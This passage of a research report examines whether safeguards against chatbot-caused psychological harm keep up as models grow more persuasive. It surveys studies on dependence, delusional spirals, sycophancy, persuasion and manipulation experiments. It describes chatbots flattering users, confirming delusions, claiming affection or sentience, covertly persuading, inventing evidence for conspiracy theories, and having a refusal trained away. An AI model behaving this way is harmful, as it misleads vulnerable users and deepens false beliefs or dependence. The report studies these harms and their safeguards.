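# Can safeguards against psychological harm keep pace with more persuasive chatbots?

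## Which harms and which safeguards are in question?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. More than one billion people now use it each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Its competitors include Anthropic's Claude and companion apps, which offer the chatbot as a friend or partner. All of them run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to continue a conversation.

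People talk to chatbots about their loneliness and fears as well as their homework and taxes. Doctors, journalists and the companies that make chatbots have described users who came to rely on one in place of other people, and users who became more convinced of false beliefs over long conversations. The companies have responded mainly by changing how the chatbots reply. But the models are getting better at changing people's minds and at seeming like company, so safeguards that work on today's chatbots may not work on later ones.

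### Dependence, delusion and sycophancy

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or closeness that harms the user or displaces other relationships. For example, a woman might write at midnight that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she would rather talk to the chatbot, and it might reply that it missed her all day and that nobody else understands her so well. Enjoying the conversation is not enough to count as dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets the threshold at signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Users sometimes notice that they are substituting a chatbot for people. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, wrote of feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they had no one else.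 Another complained to the chatbot that the poems and flowers had stopped coming.

A delusion is a false belief that stays fixed whatever the evidence. Delusion reinforcement covers replies that confirm the belief, elaborate on it or fail to question it. Suppose a man writes that the same grey van has passed his house three times and that his neighbours must be reporting on him. The chatbot answers that three times is no coincidence and offers to help him log the van's movements. If his next message builds on that answer, and the chatbot's next answer builds on his message, the exchange has become a delusional spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. For many of them, the spiral centred on the belief that the chatbot was conscious, and participants devised rituals and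 coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one session to the next.

The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out, and the case reports behind the term cannot establish that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

Delusion and emotional dependence overlap. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests models with scripted users, treats emotional dependence as one of its three delusional themes because the scripted user believes that the relationship with the chatbot is real. The two harms are still worth distinguishing, because a dependent user may hold no false belief for the chatbot to dispute.

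Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a cousin's restaurant, and the chatbot lists the risks. She replies that she had hoped for more support, and the chatbot then praises her instincts, although nothing about the restaurant has changed. Sycophancy is a trait of the model and can contribute to either harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusional thinking can arise when an already vulnerable user talks to a sycophantic model that also makes things up.

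### Why training on human ratings rewards agreement

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no consistent way of dealing with people. They then tune it, commonly by the method described in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). People compare or rate replies, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their judgements. Over many rounds, the developers adjust the chatbot to give more replies that the preference model scores highly.

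The weakness of ratings is that people give them soon after reading a reply, when agreement already feels pleasant and bad advice has not yet done any harm. If raters even slightly prefer replies that take their side, the preference model learns that preference and the tuning spreads it to every conversation, even if nobody intends it.

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, found signs of this in feedback from Claude users. Conversations they flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more distorting reply. The thumbs-up result comes only from users who chose to leave feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect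 a real wish to defer. Developers now also train models on examples generated from written rules of conduct, so ratings are one of several influences, though still a central one.

The same method can counter sycophancy if the raters use different criteria. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers to mental health messages or rated the safety of replies.

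### Two kinds of safeguard

That update is an output-level safeguard, a measure that changes or blocks what the chatbot says. System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, are also output-level safeguards, as are filters. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers, which screen material in real time by sorting it into categories, and a router that directs sensitive conversations to a chosen model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another safeguard of this kind, "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations for a limited time. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet dependence or delusion.

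Product-level safeguards, such as age limits and limits on memory, change how a company offers the chatbot or how people use it. ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions, and since September 2025 parents have been able to link their accounts to their children's and receive safety notifications. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted contact, a person an adult user names to be notified when that user may need support.

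The two kinds of safeguard are not fully separate. Another classifier usually triggers an alert to a parent, but it reads the user's messages rather than the chatbot's replies, and it can fail too. OpenAI announced a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 that combines both kinds of safeguard, with parental alerts and less "friend"-like behaviour. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, but no alert arrived.

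One weakness of output-level safeguards is safeguard erosion, a fall in protection between model versions or during a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in longer conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

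### How many people show signs of trouble

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of three kinds of psychological trouble each week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, first for 800 million users and then for one billion, assuming the rates have not changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users | Share of messages |
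|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together to get a total number of people, because one person can appear in more than one row. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone in a manic episode who asks it for a recipe and mentions not having slept for five days could fall into the first row, even if ChatGPT handled every reply well.

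OpenAI also warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods develop. When a condition is rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.07% in the first row. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate. Comparing the estimates with earlier years is also hard, because OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times story that appeared in Khaleej Times.

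OpenAI's mental health posts of February and May 2026 gave no new rates. The closest thing to an update is a study of Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. The first figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users by what they wrote, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations by what the chatbot wrote back. Their severe grade also includes fabricating information as well as confirming delusions. In 0.048% of conversations, they saw signs that a user's view of reality had actually been distorted, for instance that the user had acted on a false belief. They regard that as a lower bound, since people who are harmed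 do not always return to the chatbot to report it.

Hospital records are a third source of evidence. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Nashville, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. In 18 of these cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. It is hard to accept their view that this rate converges with OpenAI's, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users, or of messages, in a week. Their count is also probably too low, because it includes only cases where a clinician mentioned the chatbot in the notes.

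*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that published estimates in this field differ so sharply because they may not measure the same thing. The safest reading of the estimates is that the share of troubled users is small, well under one in a hundred on OpenAI's definitions, but that with a billion users this still means hundreds of thousands of people every week.

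### What keeping pace would mean

Whether safeguards keep pace depends on more than how often a chatbot gives a bad reply. The total harm is the product of four quantities:

Total harm = users × risky exchanges per user × share of replies that fail × harm per failed reply

This formula does not come from a published study. It only helps identify which quantity a piece of evidence bears on, and nobody can yet fill in all four terms. Public data give only a very rough idea of the second term. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges*. At that volume, OpenAI's percentages imply 1.8 million messages a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or roughly three for each person flagged. For heightened attachment, they imply between four and five messages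 a week for each person showing signs of it.

An output-level safeguard acts mainly on the third factor, the share of replies that fail. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80%, but that figure covers only this factor. The safeguards keep pace if the share of failing replies falls at least as fast as the product of the other three factors grows.

Harm could grow as models gain two kinds of capability. Persuasive capability is how far a model can shift people's beliefs or actions, measured against a control group or a human persuader. If it rises, the same bad reply may do more damage, which raises the fourth factor. Relational capability is how well a model produces the signs of a relationship, such as warmth, memory of the user and expressed affection. If it rises, people may talk for longer and confide more, which raises the second factor. In *Characterizing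 Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, conversations in which the chatbot claimed affection or misrepresented its own sentience ran about twice as long as others. This is a correlation, and longer conversations leave more room for such claims. A more persuasive model that answers well might also talk someone out of a delusion, but the formula does not count such benefits.

Trends in harm are hard to interpret when several factors could explain them. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in who left feedback, or in how much users trusted the chatbot.

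The four factors are not independent, either, because in a spiral one failed reply leads to further risky exchanges. The concept of a failed reply also fits delusion much better than dependence. One of OpenAI's examples of improved behaviour is an answer to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The answer recommends human company and would pass any reasonable check, but it also tells the user "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud" and closes with a question that invites another message. A user could receive a thousand replies of that quality and still withdraw from other people. A count of failed replies would miss this harm because it would come from the number of exchanges.

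## Are chatbots becoming more persuasive, and why?

The damage a bad reply does depends partly on how persuasive the model is. Researchers mostly measure persuasiveness in the same way. A participant rates a policy proposal from 0 to 100, talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the proposal again. The effect is how many points closer to the chatbot's side these participants end up, on average, than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

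By this measure, chatbots have overtaken people within about three years. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans, though results varied widely between studies. More recent models are more persuasive than humans, even professional persuaders.

### AI against expert persuaders

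Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

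In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a human or with a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the models to argue with facts and evidence, because earlier work had found this approach the most persuasive. All the human groups except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

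| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
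| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the ten proposals themselves. The AI's lead in the last row comes only from the coaching experiment. On a like-for-like comparison, coaching cut the lead over the debaters from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The researchers found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI when they estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, was four points behind the AI. Of the participants who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

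The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence, so the researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the gap between the two, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, Claude would be only about twice as effective. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a much smaller decision than leaving a job or stopping a medicine.

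Most of the effect on opinions later wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effect had disappeared for both.

### Why the AI wins

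The coaching tool let the debaters study and copy their AI opponent. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

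Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. A slow, brief chatbot could still do harm, because the restricted AI still moved people by nearly ten points.

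The extra words are mostly facts, or at least statements that look like facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so something else that comes with long replies might explain part of the effect, although the number of claims predicted it better than word count did. Accuracy mattered less, and participants were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied when a larger share of the claims was false.

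An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested the possible causes more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to a model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
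| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The second row matters most for safeguards. The researchers believe that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in how OpenAI tuned them, though nobody outside the company knows what changed. The later version was considerably more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was more than 12 percentage points lower. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be much larger. A routine update can therefore make a model much more persuasive, and this is hard to predict from the model's size.

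The third row describes a model similar to the preference models that developers use to tune chatbots. The researchers trained it to predict which reply would change someone's mind, rather than which one people would like, and used it to choose among drafts. A small model that anyone can download went from about six points to nine with this method, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company would therefore not need a leading laboratory's budget to build a very persuasive chatbot.

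Packing in information makes chatbots more persuasive, and false claims seem to be a by-product of this rather than the reason it persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly good news, because it suggests a developer could make a model more accurate without making it less convincing. But it also means that accuracy alone would not make a model less convincing when it argues for something harmful.

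In a later study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an altered version of a small model, which refused fewer requests than the original but still refused to make texts more persuasive. Training it on conspiracy websites overcame this refusal. They then trained it on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Each of 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues from one version of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by about 70%. Training on the pairs added nothing, and GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite: imitating successful conversations brought no clear gain, while learning to tell better replies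 from worse ones did. Their result deserves more weight because Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts, did not preregister the study, and built both of the later training stages from the same small set of arguments. But both teams made a small model noticeably more persuasive with fairly cheap training.

Differences between finished products also reflect developers' choices. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

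Information about the user made the models only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to their weaknesses. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring added little to a generic message. They found that interaction added little too, but in the much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message. These results don't show what a chatbot with a long memory could do. A companion app may hold months of confessions about a divorce or a parent's death, and no model in these experiments had anything similar. In the British experiments, the model received at most a person's opinions, their reasons and some demographic details.

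### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation means trying to get around a person's reasoning, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting a fear, whereas supplying facts, even selectively, leaves people free to weigh them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

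Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal. In one condition, the model was told to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their new opinions, including with real money. The model manipulated people when told to and could change their beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country.

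The most useful finding for safeguards is that the number of manipulative techniques a model used did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A developer could train a model to use fewer of them and still not know whether it had less influence over its users. Finding out requires measuring the model's effects on people as well as what it writes.

### Why the effect shrinks outside experiments

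In all these experiments, participants have agreed to discuss a topic with the chatbot, often for pay, and most finish the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot as they please. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

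Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through a debate.

The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage somewhat. That conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade, and the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggests that most of it would have faded. The covert chatbot could also try to persuade only when the subject came up, which may not have been often for an economic policy. But timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

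Evidence from politics supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very few. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The savings from using AI are also limited. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional means.

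This argument works well for elections but not for dependence and delusion. The man who thinks his neighbours are reporting on him opens the chatbot himself, brings up the grey van, and may do it again the next evening. The chatbot has his attention without a campaign, and if it agrees with him, it has no settled view to overcome. His situation is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of covert argument, except that he can repeat it as often as he likes.

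If a slant that surfaces now and then has almost no effect, as the covert experiment suggests, a chatbot's general leanings are probably a minor concern. Long conversations about the belief itself are a bigger one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasive skill can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. If models keep getting better at this, they might talk more people out of false beliefs than into them, which is the best reason to doubt that more persuasive models will do more harm.

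Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth has a built-in advantage in persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three of their four experiments.

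| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with standard GPT-4o, which supplied invented evidence. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because when asked to promote a false belief, the standard model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

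Truth did have some advantages. Very large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. With the unprotected model, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In a second conversation, the chatbot admitted the deception and rebutted its own false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory ended at 10%.

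Participants still preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more than it did among people whose theory the chatbot had argued against. Costello and colleagues suggest this happened because participants had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued for those theories was taking their side. A developer that tunes its models on user ratings would therefore reward the misleading conversations.

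In the third row of the table, one added instruction cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the helpful effect almost intact, which is encouraging for output-level safeguards. It couldn't have removed the harm completely, since a selection of accurate facts can still point to a false conclusion. In the fourth experiment, a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. So on this task, the safeguard improved between model versions while persuasive capability was rising.

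However, this task is fairly easy to recognise, because the model was told explicitly to promote a conspiracy theory, and it could refuse. A user who asks whether seeing the same van three times is a coincidence gives no such instruction. To avoid reinforcing a false belief that he is being followed, the model has to detect that the belief is false from what he tells it, and often it has no way to check.

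The success of the corrections may not carry over to delusions either. Participants were unsure of the theory to begin with and had held their new confidence for only a few minutes. A delusion, by definition, persists despite contrary evidence, and someone who has one may have organised months of their life around it.

### From opinions to psychological harm

Researchers know little about who is most susceptible to a persuasive chatbot, and most of what they know concerns politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked 14 participant characteristics, and only two clearly affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was larger among people who disagreed with the proposal at the start, perhaps because they had more room to move towards agreement, and slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. It held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so the AI's advantage is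 broad. But because these results compare AI with human persuaders, they don't identify the people whom AI influences most.

Strong opinions offer only limited protection against persuasion by chatbots. In Lin and colleagues' study of election campaigns, chatting with a chatbot for about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the shift also occurred among committed partisans.

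Attitudes to AI also seem to matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it, and when they stop arguing they also stop defending their own view. This weakens the hope that people will be on their guard once they know they're talking to a machine.

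People are more guarded when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label identifying the chatbot as AI had little effect, but a notice that disclosed its aim and showed its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues studied. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade had a protective effect, in two studies with 3,208 participants. It built on earlier evidence that people who distrust AI are less open to its arguments.

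Neither remedy is well suited to dependence or delusion. A chatbot that confirms a user's suspicions usually has no hidden instruction to disclose. It agrees because agreement scored well in training. And a user who depends on a chatbot is unlikely to distrust it.

Another difference is that most of these chatbots tried to move people away from what they thought, whereas a chatbot that reinforces a delusion strengthens a belief the person already holds. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested both kinds of influence. Conversations that challenged people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but conversations that supported those views did not make them more confident. If the same held for delusions, a chatbot's agreement would do less harm than many people fear, and a chatbot that disagreed could do real good.

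There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Someone who is already confident has little room to move up a rating scale, so an experiment of this kind can easily miss an increase. Costello and colleagues started with undecided people and did find large increases. This suggests that a chatbot's agreement may be most dangerous early, when a person is still asking whether the van means anything. Confidence ratings also capture only part of the harm. A man may be no more certain about his neighbours than he was last week, but he is worse off if he now has a log of the van's movements and a plan to confront them.

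The experiments also included very few people at serious risk. Both of the large British studies recruited participants from a commercial survey panel. If signs of psychosis or mania were as common there as among ChatGPT's weekly users, a sample of 6,923 people would include about five with such signs. Even if those five had reacted dramatically, the averages would hardly have changed. In the Nashville hospital records, by contrast, most of the patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use already had symptoms that the chatbot could amplify. Researchers cannot ethically try to deepen such a patient's delusion, so direct evidence on this group will have to come from chat logs, medical records and simulated users.

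The other large gap in the evidence is whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list among the questions for future research. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a single conversation remained after one month, and the September 2026 follow-up found only a small effect after several months. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has the next conversation long before the effect of the last one has worn off. If the effects do add up, the second factor in the formula for total harm, risky exchanges per user, would be at least as important as the effect of any one reply.

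Which skills have improved may matter too. The experiments on opinions mostly show models getting better at producing relevant facts quickly. In the 2025 study, instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw them out with sympathetic questions, worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. But models' strengths aren't limited to facts. In the donation experiment, participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, and said it had done more to help them plan a donation and build up their commitment. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, and the conversations lasted only about ten minutes.

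In all the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the persuader was a stranger. The researchers note that text messages can be unusually effective between people who already know each other, so AI might not out-persuade a trusted friend or doctor. By the same reasoning, a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for months may be more persuasive than a stranger, but the experiments did not include one.

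## What makes users emotionally dependent on a chatbot?

Researchers have proposed six features that could turn daily use of a chatbot into emotional dependence. They are constant availability, warmth, memory of the user, expressions of affection, flattery, and the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Experiments support a role for affection and flattery. The case for constant availability and the lack of an end rests mostly on arguments and correlations, and the best experiment on memory found almost no effect.

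### Warmth and expressed affection

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests this question most directly. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. Higher settings made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show a personal interest in the user, while lower settings made it formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

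The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with the versions that avoided one.

| Measure | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI for advice or to discuss problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
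| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Enjoyment moved in the opposite direction. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the lead shrank to four points. Sadness at parting grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and see a growing gap between the two as a possible route to dependence.

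About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. But this pattern isn't enough to diagnose dependence. The same figures imply that about a fifth of the people who talked to a distant version showed it too, and some of them may have rated the AI inconsistently from week to week.

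The dial changed warmth and affection together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters more. An earlier trial suggests that an expressive manner alone may not be enough to make users dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

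For the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But they also talked for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and adjusting for time hides any dependence that came from the extra use. The researchers also found the text version more empathetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

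### Memory

Many people expect a chatbot to become harder to leave once it knows personal details about them, such as a divorce. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's memory speeds up attachment and that regulators should limit this memory in emotionally supportive conversations.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving only some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. People clearly noticed the difference, but it had almost no effect on how attached they became or how well they felt. Memory did make them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by three points out of 100. The effect may be weak partly because an affectionate manner creates an impression of memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it as 13 points more personalised.

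But twenty conversations of up to ten minutes total less than three and a half hours, so the trial is good evidence only that a few weeks of memory add little. Nobody has run a comparable trial over a year.

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either was sycophantic or did not simply take their side. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who used the other one. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

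Being willing to return to a chatbot after one conversation is far from being dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so the trial separates agreement from warmth better than the dial does.

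People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot weakened this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Its users were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ).

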